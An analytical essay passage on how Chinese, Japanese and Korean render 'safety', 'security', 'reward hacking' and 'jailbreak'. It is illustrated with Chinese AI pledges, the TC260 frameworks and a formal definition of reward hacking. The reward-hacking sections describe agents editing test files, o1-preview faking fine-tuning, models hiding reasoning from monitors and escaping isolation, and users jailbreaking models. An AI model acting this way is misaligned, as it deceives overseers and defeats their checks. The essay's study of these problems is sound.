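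Translating from English into Chinese requires no such choice, but the distinction is lost. The Chinese version of *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2024), on the Australian government's cybersecurity website, uses the heading 安全设计 (ānquán shèjì, "anquan design") for its advice on secure design. The same heading could also introduce a chapter on designing robots that don't injure people. Here, readers can tell that it refers to security because the surrounding text is about attacks and vulnerabilities.

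Context helps much less when a phrase contains both ideas. "Safety-security co-assurance", which means gathering evidence for the two properties together, becomes 安全-安全协同保证 (ānquán-ānquán xiétóng bǎozhèng, "anquan-anquan joint assurance"). The engineers' slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe" becomes "if it is not anquan, it is not anquan", because Chinese uses the same word for both.

### Zhao's proposal

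Zhao proposes keeping 安全 for safety and using 安保 (ānbǎo, "peace-guard") for security, with the suffix 性 (xìng, "-ness") when security is a property of a system. 安保 already refers to guarding people and places. Zhao's example is a committee that China's embassy in Peru formed with the Peruvian police and an association of Chinese companies to protect Chinese staff and projects there. Under the proposal, AI security would be 人工智能安保 (réngōng zhìnéng ānbǎo) and cybersecurity would be 网络安保 (wǎngluò ānbǎo). Zhao considered 安防 (ānfáng, "peace-defend") but thought it too closely associated with cameras, door locks and burglar alarms.

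Zhao thinks the strongest objection to the plan is that laws, standards, textbooks and job qualifications already use the established terms, but replies that these can keep their names. Writers would cite a law by its official title, with 网络安全, and note that their own article calls the field 网络安保. New textbooks and glossaries could do the same. Zhao also argues that the old usage gets harder to fix as it spreads through forms and databases, and accepts that 安保 will disappear if people don't find it useful.

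This makes the proposal easy to try, but switching would cause new confusion. Readers who saw 安全 in a paper would have to work out whether its author had adopted the narrower meaning. Anyone searching for cybersecurity research would need two Chinese terms instead of one.

Another objection is that 安保 doesn't sound like computing. Zhao replies that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" all came from outside computing, and that a word associated with public protection suits technologies that now affect public life. But those three words named things that had no settled name. 安保 would have to compete with a word that every Chinese engineer already uses. It also looks very similar to 保安 (bǎo'ān, "guard-peace"), the ordinary word for the guard at the gate of a block of flats. This resemblance could invite jokes, and Zhao doesn't discuss it.

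Zhao's best reply answers the objection that safety and security are too intertwined to separate. In medicine, Zhao argues, causes, symptoms and treatments are also intertwined, but doctors still need a word for each. Zhao also cites Johnson and Kelly, who recommend that safety and security teams work largely independently and exchange information at agreed points. The car example supports keeping the concepts separate, since a reviewer must distinguish an attack from a safety claim to ask how one affects the other.

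Zhao grants that Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security, but complains that they have to explain it each time because there is no short way to record it in titles, keywords and checklists. This is more plausible than saying that Chinese speakers can't think of the two separately. However, Zhao's car example is hypothetical, and Zhao offers no survey, accident report or count of misunderstandings to show how large the problem is. Zhao's own writing rules include the simpler remedy of putting the English word in brackets at first use. This may solve most of the problem in a single article, though it helps less with a one-word field on a form.

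### Two words in Japanese and Korean

Korean already has roughly the division that Zhao wants. 안전 (anjeon, "peace-whole"), the Korean reading of 安全, is the word for safety on roads, on building sites and in food. 보안 (boan, "guard-peace") is the word for computer security and airport screening. A Korean writer can contrast AI 안전 with AI 보안 and expect newcomers to understand. Korean is therefore a counterexample to the Center for AI Policy's assertion, made without giving evidence, that English is one of few languages to make the distinction.

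In Japanese, 安全 (anzen) usually means safety, as in 安全運転 (anzen unten, "safe driving"), while computer security is セキュリティ (sekyuriti), borrowed from English. Safety also has a borrowed form, セーフティ (sēfuti), familiar from セーフティネット (sēfuti netto, "safety net"). A Japanese writer on AI safety can therefore use 安全, which is plainer, or セーフティ, which makes the link to the English term obvious and pairs with セキュリティ. Japan's AI safety institute uses セーフティ in its name, and Korea's uses 안전.

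The division is less clear for national security. The Japanese term is 安全保障 (anzen hoshō, "safety guarantee"), which contains the word for safety. The Korean term is 안보 (anbo), short for 안전보장 (anjeon bojang, "safety guarantee"). Its Chinese characters are 安保, the same as in Zhao's proposed term. In Japan, 安保 (anpo) recalls the security treaty with the United States and the mass protests against it in 1960. A Japanese or Korean colleague could therefore think Zhao's word for computer security refers to defence policy.

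### The companies' pledge

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the 人工智能安全承诺 (réngōng zhìnéng ānquán chéngnuò, "AI anquan commitments"). The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, notes that the companies' English version uses "AI safety and security" where the Chinese title has only 安全 (ānquán).

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has only "Safety" in its English title, but its English text also uses "security". The signatories promise "safety teams", "safety and security testing" and "infrastructure security". They also promise to assess new applications for "security risks" such as bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". If a recruitment tool marks women down and nobody has tampered with it, that is a safety problem by the formula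 and by intent, so an English-speaking engineer would find "security" an odd word for it.

CAICT led an expanded version in July 2025, and CAICT's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) sets out its Chinese and English texts paragraph by paragraph. This makes it possible to see how the translators handled each use of 安全:

| Chinese phrase | Official English |
|---|---|
| 模型安全测试 (móxíng ānquán cèshì, "model anquan testing") | "security and safety testing for AI models" |
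| 安全可靠性 (ānquán kěkàoxìng, "anquan reliability") | "safety and reliability" |
| 数据安全 (shùjù ānquán, "data anquan") | "data security" |
| 安全隐患 (ānquán yǐnhuàn, "anquan hidden dangers") | "security vulnerabilities" |
| 安全治理 (ānquán zhìlǐ, "anquan governance") | "safety and security governance" in one place, "safety, security and governance" in three others |

Most of these choices are sensible. The translators used "security" for data and break-ins, "safety" beside reliability, and both words where the Chinese could mean either. They translated 安全治理 less consistently. In one commitment, governance is something the companies apply to safety and security, but elsewhere it is a separate item on a list, even though the Chinese phrase is the same.

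The order of the English words also changed, from "safety and security" in the December text to "security and safety" in many places in the July text, including its title. This could reflect a new priority or just a different translator. It's impossible to tell which from the Chinese, because the single word 安全 covers both English words.

Another difference suggests the translators were thinking of foreign readers. The July Chinese text presents self-discipline as a way to win 社会信任 (shèhuì xìnrèn, "society's trust"), while the English version refers to the trust of "the international community". The network that launched the expanded version puts development before 安全 in its Chinese name, but the order is reversed in its English name, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

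### One framework, two English titles

The committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI translates 安全 (ānquán) as "security" in its own name and as "safety" in the title of its AI governance framework. The committee is the 全国网络安全标准化技术委员会 (quánguó wǎngluò ānquán biāozhǔnhuà jìshù wěiyuánhuì, "national network anquan standardisation technical committee"), and its official English name is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260. On 9 September 2024 it released the 人工智能安全治理框架 (réngōng zhìnéng ānquán zhìlǐ kuàngjià, "AI anquan governance framework"), a non-binding guide to AI risks and ways to manage them. TC260 supplied the English text itself, under the title *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024).

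Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) names two issuing bodies, TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT-CC. Both are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, notes in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) that the original document was bilingual. The issuing bodies therefore chose the word "safety" themselves for both versions.

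Some outside writers have nevertheless used "Security". CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025) reports that Chinese officials want AI development to be "secure, trustworthy, and controllable". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which translates the regulator's announcement, uses "safe" instead of "secure". CADE's page contains a stray line attributing text to ChatGPT, so a language model may have chosen "secure". Journalists have been inconsistent too. Jiang's China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025) uses "Safety" for version 2.0 but links to an earlier headline about a "security governance framework".

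"Security" is a reasonable translation, because a cybersecurity committee issued the framework, both versions came out during China's annual cybersecurity week, and the risks include stolen models and cyberattacks. The official English text also switches between the words. It warns that errors by AI models will pose "security threats" to users' "personal safety", even though a model can make errors without being attacked. But an English reader who sees only the title might expect "Safety" to refer to accidents and "Security" to refer to hackers or the state.

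Translators once favoured "security" more strongly. DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford, titled its excerpts from a CAICT white paper *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019). Yet the risks in the white paper included algorithms that people can't explain and even unemployment, described as a "societal security" risk. The word 安全 covers both safety and security, and in 2025 CAICT used "Security and Safety" in an English title of its own.

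### Whether 安全 has taken in international safety concerns

In an interview with Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that when the Communist Party had talked about 安全 in AI, it had mostly meant ideology, political stability and control of content. He believes that over the previous year, some official uses of 人工智能安全 had moved closer to the Western sense of AI safety, which includes catastrophic risks from very capable systems.

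*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) relies largely on a policy document that the Party leadership adopted in July 2024. The document's official English version calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The word "safety" proves little by itself, but Sheehan notes that the clause follows measures on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological hazards, while AI-generated content comes up in a different section. This placement suggests that the Party had large-scale threats to the public in mind.

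The official explanations were less clear. One mentioned employment, privacy and international relations, but not the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss. A later article in People's Daily came closer to discussing those risks, calling for research on the safety and controllability of large general-purpose models. Sheehan concludes that it remains unclear exactly which risks the Party means, and writes "safety/security" in English wherever the Chinese could mean either.

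In a July 2025 article for the China Media Project, Alex Colville, who had interviewed Sheehan, warned that similar words can hide different priorities and argued that Chinese standards put the Party's political security first. The article was partly a response to Singer (2025), another Carnegie researcher, who had cited the companies' pledge as evidence of a "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking on catastrophic risks.

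The China Media Project's main evidence is the standard whose title CSET translated. The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least once a month, and guard against 31 main risks, the first of which is violating core socialist values. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy for human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the pledge also contributed to the standards, so the China Media Project infers that the standards are probably a fair guide to what the pledge means by "safety and security".

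It also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's cultural work instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. One question is a small test, but the answers fit the standard's political priorities.

The inference from the standards to the pledge is weaker. A company has to meet the standards before it can legally launch a public chatbot in China, so helping to write them doesn't show what it means by 安全 in other contexts. The English pledge mentions neither core socialist values nor political content, and much of it concerns poisoned training data, leaks of private information and weaknesses in computer systems. But the pledge offers only modest support for Singer's reading. Its clearest reference to AI escaping control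 is the phrase "uncontrollable elements", which the July 2025 version replaces with language about preventing misuse in high-risk settings.

Sheehan and the China Media Project are mostly describing different documents, and both could be right. Sheehan told Colville that deepfakes would not fall under the newer sense of 人工智能安全, and that to senior politicians they sound like a compliance issue for the internet regulator. In October 2025 Sheehan and Singer wrote that control of politically sensitive content had been the main force behind China's binding AI rules and that this was unlikely to change, but they also saw growing attention to large-scale risks in version 2.0 of TC260's framework. A Chinese company can therefore use 安全测试 (ānquán cèshì, "anquan testing") to mean testing a model for politically forbidden answers or for dangerous autonomous behaviour.

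## Reward hacking

Reward hacking can happen without an attacker, so by the usual distinction it is a safety problem, not a security problem. The word "hacking" comes from computer security, however, and translators have had to decide whether to keep it. Chinese writers have used words for cracking, hackers, cheating and manipulation. The usual Japanese and Korean terms transliterate "hacking", which in both languages normally means breaking into computers.

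### A definition and two coding agents

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Reward hacking happens when optimising a proxy reward function, R̃, leads to poor performance on the true reward function, R. The true reward measures what the designers want, and the proxy is the imperfect score used in training.

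Some notation makes this exact. A policy, π, is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. J(π) is the total true reward that an agent following π can expect to collect, and J̃(π) is the total proxy reward it can expect. The proxy is hackable if the agent has two policies available, π₁ and π₂, for which

J̃(π₂) > J̃(π₁) but J(π₂) < J(π₁).

A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy π₁ to another policy π₂ improves the score but worsens the result. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

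Suppose a developer wants a program with ten functions, writes one test for each, and gives coding agents one point for every test that passes. One agent gets seven functions to work and earns seven points. Another gets only two to work but earns ten points, because it edits the test files so that every test passes whatever the code does.

| | Proxy reward (tests passed) | True reward (functions that work) |
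|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 7 | 7 |
| Test-editing agent | 10 | 2 |

The second agent scores three points more but delivers five fewer working functions, so the proxy is hackable, and training on it favours the second agent. The online explainer *Reward Hacking* describes this familiar case: "Reward passing tests, and an agent learns to edit the tests."

Reward hacking involves no attack from outside the system. The developer wrote the tests, the training process assigned the points, and the agent changed files it had permission to change. If a competitor had slipped false tests into the developer's files, that would be an attack, but an honest agent might then lose points too.

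Whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies the agent can follow. If the developer makes the test files read-only, the agent can no longer edit the tests. Suppose the only remaining policies are the honest agent's and that of a lazier agent, which passes four tests with four working functions. Between these two, more points always mean more working functions, so the same proxy is now unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, some non-trivial unhackable pair of rewards exists.

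Real agents have far more than two options, and many choose partly at random. Skalse and colleagues show that when all such randomised policies are possible, a proxy is almost always hackable. The only exceptions are when the proxy and the true reward rank every policy identically, or when one of them is constant and so gives the agent nothing to aim for. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. Two linear rewards are like two flat, sloping roofs over the same floor. Unless the roofs slope in the same direction or one is level, a person walking below can always find a direction that is uphill on one and downhill on the other.

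Skalse and colleagues found that leaving terms out of a reward usually doesn't make it unhackable. A developer might try to prevent reward hacking by scoring only the app's login page, but an agent could then improve that page by breaking the rest of the app.

The definition doesn't say whether the proxy must be related to the true goal, or how badly an agent must do before its performance counts as poor. If the proxy is unrelated, failure is no surprise, and few people would call it reward hacking. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) tries to settle both questions by comparison with a reference policy, meaning the sort of behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the reward. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and optimising the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it would be under the reference policy.

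Ordinary programmers could serve as the reference for the coding task. They seldom tamper with tests, so when their tests pass, the code usually works. If they typically get six functions working, the agent that got only two working is reward hacking. An agent that edited one awkward test but got eight functions working would not be, though many people would still say it had cheated.

### Renderings in three languages

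Most translations keep "reward" or a similar word, though Chinese writers also use a plain word for cheating. The translations differ mainly in how they render "hacking".

| Rendering | Literal gloss | Ordinary uses of the part that stands for "hacking" |
|---|---|---|
| 奖励破解 (jiǎnglì pòjiě) | "reward cracking" | cracking passwords; solving crimes and hard problems |
| 奖励黑客 (jiǎnglì hēikè) | "reward hacker" | people who break into computers |
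| 回报操纵 (huíbào cāozòng) | "return manipulation" | rigging share prices |
| 作弊 (zuòbì) | "committing fraud", cheating | exams and video games |
| 報酬ハッキング (hōshū hakkingu) | "reward hacking" | breaking into computers |
| リワードハッキング (riwādo hakkingu) | "reward hacking" | breaking into computers |
| 보상 해킹 (bosang haeking) | "reward hacking" | data breaches and stolen accounts |

The Peking University survey by Ji and colleagues uses the term 奖励破解. The website ChatPaper also uses it in its Chinese version of the abstract of *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey that a group at Fudan University wrote in English. ChatPaper's version in traditional characters has the same term, 獎勵破解.

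破解 can describe a crime or an achievement. It appears in 破解版 (pòjiěbǎn, "cracked version"), a pirated copy of a program, and in 破解难题 (pòjiě nántí, "crack a hard problem"), which is said approvingly of officials. A newcomer could therefore read 奖励破解 to mean either that a model has broken through the protections around its reward or that it has worked out how to get the reward. The second reading is much closer to what happens in training.

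奖励黑客 is harder to defend, because 黑客 (literally "black guest") copies the sound of "hacker" and refers to a person. Traeai's *强化学习中的奖励黑客*, an AI-written summary of an English essay by the researcher Lilian Weng, defines 奖励黑客 as a 行为 (xíngwéi, "behaviour"). Readers can get used to this mismatch, but someone who sees the phrase without the definition could reasonably think it refers to a computer hacker.

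In the same texts' definitions of reward hacking, 代理 (dàilǐ, "acting for another") can also mean either the agent or the proxy. Traeai's summary uses it for the *agent* that exploits the reward, while ChatPaper's Chinese abstract uses 代理目标 (dàilǐ mùbiāo) for the *proxy* objective that the model exploits. Ji and colleagues mostly avoid this ambiguity by calling an agent 智能体 (zhìnéngtǐ, "intelligent body").

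Unsloth, which makes software for training language models, uses several of the Chinese words on one page. The page's heading, *RL 奖励黑客*, means "RL reward hacker", but the text below it says that reinforcement learning may 作弊 ("cheat") and calls the behaviour 回报操纵 ("return manipulation"). 回报 is a recognised term in reinforcement learning for accumulated reward, but it is also the everyday word for the return on an investment, so 回报操纵 could suggest a trader more readily than a computer intruder.

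Two other phrases, 奖励黑客攻击 (jiǎnglì hēikè gōngjī, "reward hacker attack") and 奖励攻击 (jiǎnglì gōngjī, "reward attack"), would explicitly describe an attack. A translator could easily produce the longer one by mistake by looking up "hacking" alone and putting "reward" in front, because 黑客攻击 is the normal Chinese phrase for a cyberattack. Web searches found no page that used either phrase, but the search index was mostly in English, so this is weak evidence that they are rare and doesn't show whether they occur only in machine-translated text.

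In Japanese, 報酬ハッキング translates "reward" and transliterates "hacking". Unsloth's *RLにおける報酬ハッキング* uses this term. 報酬 also means the fee a client pays a lawyer, so the phrase faintly suggests dishonest billing. The full transliteration, リワードハッキング, is the headword of Seofai's *リワードハッキング*, a glossary entry that mixes Japanese and English. Its definition begins with 報酬ハッキング, so the entry hardly shows that anyone prefers the longer form.

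Korean 보상 해킹 works the same way, but 보상 is less clear. Hangul spells two words this way, one meaning a reward and the other meaning compensation for a loss, so a Korean who has just had a car accident may think of insurance first. News reports use 해킹 when customers' data leaks, and people whose accounts are taken over say 해킹당했다 (haeking-danghaetda, "suffered hacking"), which marks them as victims. ChatPaper's Korean version of the Fudan abstract uses 보상 해킹 in the text but 보안 해킹 (boan haeking, "security hacking") in the title, which looks like a one-syllable error by a translation program.

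The more positive sense of "hack" also exists in all three languages. Chinese, Japanese and Korean borrowed "hackathon" as 黑客松 (hēikèsōng), ハッカソン (hakkason) and 해커톤 (haekeoton), and Japanese magazines offer ライフハック (raifu hakku, "life hacks"). A reader who starts from that sense could think of a clever shortcut, but the criminal sense of ハッキング and 해킹 is much more familiar.

### The same events as attack, cheating or loophole

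Calling reward hacking an *attack* presents the agent as an intruder that got into the test suite, compromised all ten tests and took points it had no right to. The fault then lies in the weak defences around the reward, and the obvious remedy is to strengthen them. The developer could lock the test files or run a clean copy of the tests on a machine the agent can't reach.

This remedy would work here, even though the description is wrong about who did it. It would not stop an agent that left the tests alone and wrote code to recognise the ten test inputs and return memorised answers. It also would not help with the racing-game boat that Laidlaw uses as an opening example. The boat collects points by repeatedly crashing into a wall instead of finishing laps, without tampering with the scoring system.

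The same goes for chatbots that learn from a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will like. If the reward model overrates flattery, the chatbot can get a high score by telling users that their poems are wonderful. Defending the reward model against intruders would not fix that flaw.

Describing reward hacking as "cheating" implies that the agent couldn't finish the job, so it doctored the tests and hoped nobody would check. This places the fault in the model's character, so the remedy is discipline, such as penalising edits to the tests or training the model to be honest about failure.

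English speakers often describe reward hacking as cheating. Hasegawa-Johnson's lecture slides, *Reward Hacking*, move straight on to "AI that lies and cheats". MIRI's review *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models use more sophisticated methods.

Calling reward hacking "cheating" hides a weakness of discipline as a remedy. Misbehavior has to be detected before it can be penalized, and in training the detection becomes part of the score. Developers can have a monitor read a model's written reasoning and lower its score for suspicious plans. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on an alignment forum, points out that a model can then learn to obscure its reasoning, which avoids the penalty without making the model any more honest. The penalty intended to prevent reward hacking thus becomes another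 proxy that the model can exploit.

Calling reward hacking a *loophole* places any blame on whoever wrote the reward. The developer promised a point for every passing test and never said the tests had to stay unchanged. The remedy is to rewrite the rule, perhaps by awarding points only for the original tests and adding some that the agent never sees.

The story of King Midas is an old literary example of this version. Van Roy (2025) begins *Reward Learning*, a Stanford lecture, with Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold and loses his food, his water and his daughter. In Van Roy's telling, a genie grants the wish exactly as stated, and the king is at fault for stating it badly. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) also use Midas in *Specification gaming*, but their other example is a student who copies a classmate's homework to earn a reward for good marks. A teacher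 would call this cheating, but *Specification gaming* describes it as behaviour that meets the literal terms of the task without achieving its purpose, so the same act can be framed both ways.

Rewriting the reward is the most natural response to the formal definition, but the roof argument implies limits on what this can achieve. Closing one loophole removes only one way of scoring well with bad code. Unless the new reward ranks policies the same way the true one does, some randomised policy will still raise the score and produce a worse result. In the online explainer's example, developers penalise answers longer than 200 tokens and get 199-token answers with the useful part cut off.

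Other remedies don't follow from any of the three words. Ji and colleagues describe cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the human and the agent are supposed to maximise the same reward but only the human knows what it is. The agent has to infer it by watching the human and asking questions. An agent unsure whether the developer wanted the tests changed would have a reason to ask first.

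Laidlaw proposes penalising the agent for straying from the reference policy. Laidlaw proved a lower bound on the gain in true reward, which rises with the gain in proxy reward and falls as the agent departs from the reference policy. Developers can calculate this bound, so training can raise it without measuring the true reward. Developers already apply a penalty of this kind, usually based on how much the agent's choice of actions has changed. Laidlaw's version also counts how often the agent enters unfamiliar situations, and it worked better than the usual penalty in tests across five realistic environments.

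### How East Asian authors explain the term

If words such as 破解 and 해킹 had led East Asian writers to see reward hacking as an outside attack, their explanations should mention an attacker.

In the Peking University survey, Ji and colleagues attribute reward hacking, along with deception and manipulation, to AI systems that 自信地 (zìxìn de, "confidently") optimise a wrongly specified goal without questioning it. Their account involves no human hacker. They write that human feedback can be open to 篡改 (cuàngǎi, "tampering"), but the danger they describe there comes from the system meant to learn from it. They also state that alignment failures can arise naturally, without misuse by 恶意行为者 (èyì xíngwéizhě, "malicious actors"), and they discuss criminals and terrorists separately, under risks outside alignment.

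The survey uses 攻击 (gōngjī, "attack") in a different term, 对抗攻击 (duìkàng gōngjī, "adversarial attack"). Its example is a user whose jailbreak prompt makes a model carry out a harmful request. So although the survey's term for reward hacking contains 破解, its vocabulary distinguishes reward hacking from adversarial attacks.

The Fudan survey's wording is closer to the language of security. Its English abstract calls reward hacking a "systemic vulnerability", which ChatPaper translates as 系统性漏洞 (xìtǒngxìng lòudòng, "systemic leak-hole") in simplified Chinese, 系統性弱點 (xìtǒngxìng ruòdiǎn, "systemic weak point") in traditional Chinese, and 체계적인 취약점 (chegyejeogin chwiyakjeom, "systematic weak point") in Korean.

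The Chinese word 漏洞 means both a security hole in software and a loophole in a law or contract. It can therefore describe reward hacking either as an attack or as the use of a loophole, two accounts that assign blame differently in English. Readers need the next clause to tell which is meant.

In the Chinese version of Wang and colleagues' abstract, the model uses flaws in the reward signal it learned from to maximise the proxy objective, without achieving the task's purpose. The Korean version uses a harsher verb, 악용하다 (agyonghada, "to put to bad use"), but still describes the model as the one doing it. The survey's theory, the "proxy compression hypothesis", starts from the fact that a reward compresses complicated human goals into a much simpler signal. Strong optimisation then magnifies whatever the signal left out, and the model and its evaluator adapt to each other. The symptoms it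 lists include long-winded answers, flattery and overfitting to benchmarks, and none of them requires anyone to break into a system.

Unsloth's documentation is a good test of how much a word matters when an explanation accompanies it. The Japanese page says that reinforcement learning can ごまかす (gomakasu, "fudge" or "cheat") by learning a 手口 (teguchi), a word Japanese crime reports use for an offender's method, or a 抜け穴 (nukeana, "slip-out hole"), which means a loophole. Within two sentences, the page uses words for a hack, a cheat, a criminal's method and a loophole. They all describe a model that alters unit tests to pass a coding challenge, much like the second agent above.

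Unsloth's Chinese page uses the verb 对抗 (duìkàng, "fight" or "counter") for dealing with reward hacking, which sounds like a defence against an enemy. Unsloth was training a model to write fast code for multiplying matrices, and the model edited the timing function, stored results for reuse or handed the work to existing software libraries. Unsloth calls the last of these 懒惰 (lǎnduò, "laziness") and deals with it by checking whether the code imports any libraries from outside standard Python. The wording suggests a hacker or a lazy cheat, but the fix is to change the rules of the exercise.

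None of these explanations mentions an outside attacker. For Chinese AI research, the Peking survey gives no support to the external-attack reading, and the Fudan survey gives very little, because the "vulnerability" it describes is a flaw in the reward. Two surveys are a small sample, and the Fudan group wrote theirs in English. The other texts look like translations or summaries of English ones. Even a translator who pictured an outside attacker would have to translate the English explanation, so these texts are better evidence of what readers are told than of what the translators understood.

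That limit matters most for Japanese and Korean, where all of the examples appear to come from English. They show that the standard translations can appear alongside a correct explanation, but not how a Japanese or Korean researcher explains reward hacking to colleagues in writing, or how a journalist interprets 보상 해킹 in a news item too short to define it.

*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, by researchers in Hong Kong and at Huawei, is hard to reconcile with the idea that writers in the region see reward failures as attacks, because it explains attacks as the result of reward failures. Jailbreaks come from outside the system, but the paper argues that models are vulnerable to them because the reward function failed to capture the intended behaviour during alignment. On this account, whoever specified the reward is partly at fault. The researchers propose a measure of the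 failure, ReGap, and use it to find harmful prompts and to generate new ones for testing.

### The English term has the same problem

The word "hacking" also leads English speakers to think of security. The security company Promptfoo includes reward hacking in a database of vulnerabilities, under the title *Learned Reward Model Hacking*. The entry describes language models as "vulnerable to reward hacking", as if something were being done to them, but in the next sentence the model exploits accidental patterns in its reward. It is hard to treat the model as both target and attacker, but the format of a vulnerability database has no better place for the problem.

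IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* blurs the distinction between a model exploiting a reward and a user defeating a safeguard in another way. Its title attributes misbehavior to the training environment, and the article describes models that learn to exploit loopholes for reward. But it opens with a developer whose model refuses every harmful request in testing, only for a user to get past its filters the next day.

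The conference website lists the founding definition of reward hacking, by Skalse and colleagues, under "Reward Gaming", while the paper itself is titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. The abstract uses "reward hacking" in both places. "Gaming" suggests bending the rules and "hacking" suggests breaking in, so a translator who starts from the website could reasonably choose a different Chinese or Korean word from one who starts from the PDF.

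The English term itself covers two things, which *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates. One is misspecified-reward exploitation, in which training reinforces behaviour that scores highly on the reward function but that the developers would have preferred not to reward. The flattering chatbot is an example, as is a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one but learned to flip the red one over. Nobody can diagnose this from the behaviour alone, because it depends on the reward the model was trained on.

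In task gaming, a model takes a shortcut on a task given in a prompt. Researchers at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning program run faster without changing what the program did. After several failed attempts, the model had the program copy an existing model and add a little random noise, so that the result looked fine-tuned. Another model passed its tests by changing the code that checks whether two values are equal so that the check always passed. A chatbot asked for a haiku about nature, to be scored on its syllables and its number of nature words, wrote lines made up almost entirely of words like "tree" and "leaf".

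The test-editing agent may be exploiting a misspecified reward, gaming the task, or both. If training rewarded it for passing tests and it learned to edit them, it is doing both. If a user asks a finished product to "make all the tests pass" and it edits them, it is gaming the task, but training may never have rewarded such edits. In experiments cited in the forum post, models learned to game tasks even though every training label was correct, or after training on documents about reward hacking. Another possibility, presented in the post as speculation, is that training on well-designed tasks makes models so persistent that they cheat rather than give up.

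A better reward or a more secure test environment helps with misspecified-reward exploitation. When the reward isn't at fault, the post suggests working on the model's dispositions so that it is more likely to admit failure. The post recommends using "reward hacking" only for the training problem and "task gaming" for the other, but this usage isn't yet standard. Rogero's review, for example, explains reward hacking as something models learn because training reinforces high scores, then cites cheating on tests as evidence of it, although the cheating could have other causes.

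The East Asian renderings inherit this ambiguity from the word "reward". 奖励, 報酬 and 보상 all translate it, and so all imply that a training reward caused the behavior, even when a finished model has only a user's instructions to work from. A Chinese translator who wanted to follow the forum post's advice could keep 奖励破解 for the training problem and use 作弊 ("cheating") for task gaming. 作弊 doesn't refer to a reward and is familiar to anyone who has sat an exam, but it again suggests a guilty pupil, and so implies that the model is the one that needs correcting.

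## Jailbreak, and how risk classifications divide attacks from faults

Some Chinese risk classifications published in 2026 count jailbreaks as attacks and others count them as faults, even when they use the same word for one of the two categories. Jailbreaks should be easier to classify than this suggests because, unlike reward hacking, they need an outside party, the user who writes the prompt.

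### Who escapes

The usual renderings all refer to escaping from prison. Chinese has 越狱 (yuèyù, "climb-over prison") and Korean has 탈옥 (tarok, "slip-out prison"). Japanese writers use either 脱獄 (datsugoku), which has the same Chinese roots as the Korean word, or ジェイルブレイク (jeirubureiku), which copies the English sound. Like *jailbreak* in English, 越狱, 脱獄 and 탈옥 were applied first to prisoners, then to iPhones and later to chatbots. Koreans call a jailbroken phone a 탈옥폰 (tarok-pon), and some banking apps won't run on one.

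In ordinary use, each of these verbs describes a prisoner escaping. A phone can't escape by itself, so for what its owner does, Japanese speakers can use the causative 脱獄させる (datsugoku saseru, "make it escape"), and Korean speakers can use the equivalent 탈옥시키다 (tarok-sikida). The Chinese phrase is 给手机越狱 (gěi shǒujī yuèyù, "do a prison escape for the phone"). Applied to AI, this wording makes the model the prisoner and the user an accomplice who arranges its escape.

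越狱 is also the Chinese title of the American television series *Prison Break*, whose hero gets himself locked up to free his wrongly convicted brother. Chinese texts on AI risk portray the user who helps a model "escape" less favorably. CAICT wrote in its January 2026 report that ordinary users can achieve 越狱 by 诱导 (yòudǎo, "luring") a model in plain language, so anyone can become an 攻击者 (gōngjīzhě, "attacker"). Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the harsher verb 诱骗 (yòupiàn, "lure-cheat") in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*. Both verbs make the model sound more like a dupe than a prisoner who wants to get out.

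Jia and colleagues mention 越狱 as an example of a malicious attack, but they call this type of prompt 越权提示 (yuèquán tíshì, "exceed-authority prompt"). An official commits 越权 by signing something that only a superior may sign. The standards committee TC260 also avoids the prison image. The list of inherent risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes an attacker leading a model to 绕过安全护栏 (ràoguò ānquán hùlán, "go round the safety guardrail").

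The Chinese headline AI越狱 (AI yuèyù) alone could mean either that a user had jailbroken an AI system or that the system had escaped its operators. CAICT and TC260 use other words for the second event. TC260 describes models that 突破隔离限制 (tūpò gélí xiànzhì, "break through isolation limits") during tests, and CAICT describes models that try to 逃避 (táobì, "flee" or "evade") evaluation. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) treats a broader word, 失控 (shīkòng, "lose control"), as a separate term.

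### Two meanings of "inside"

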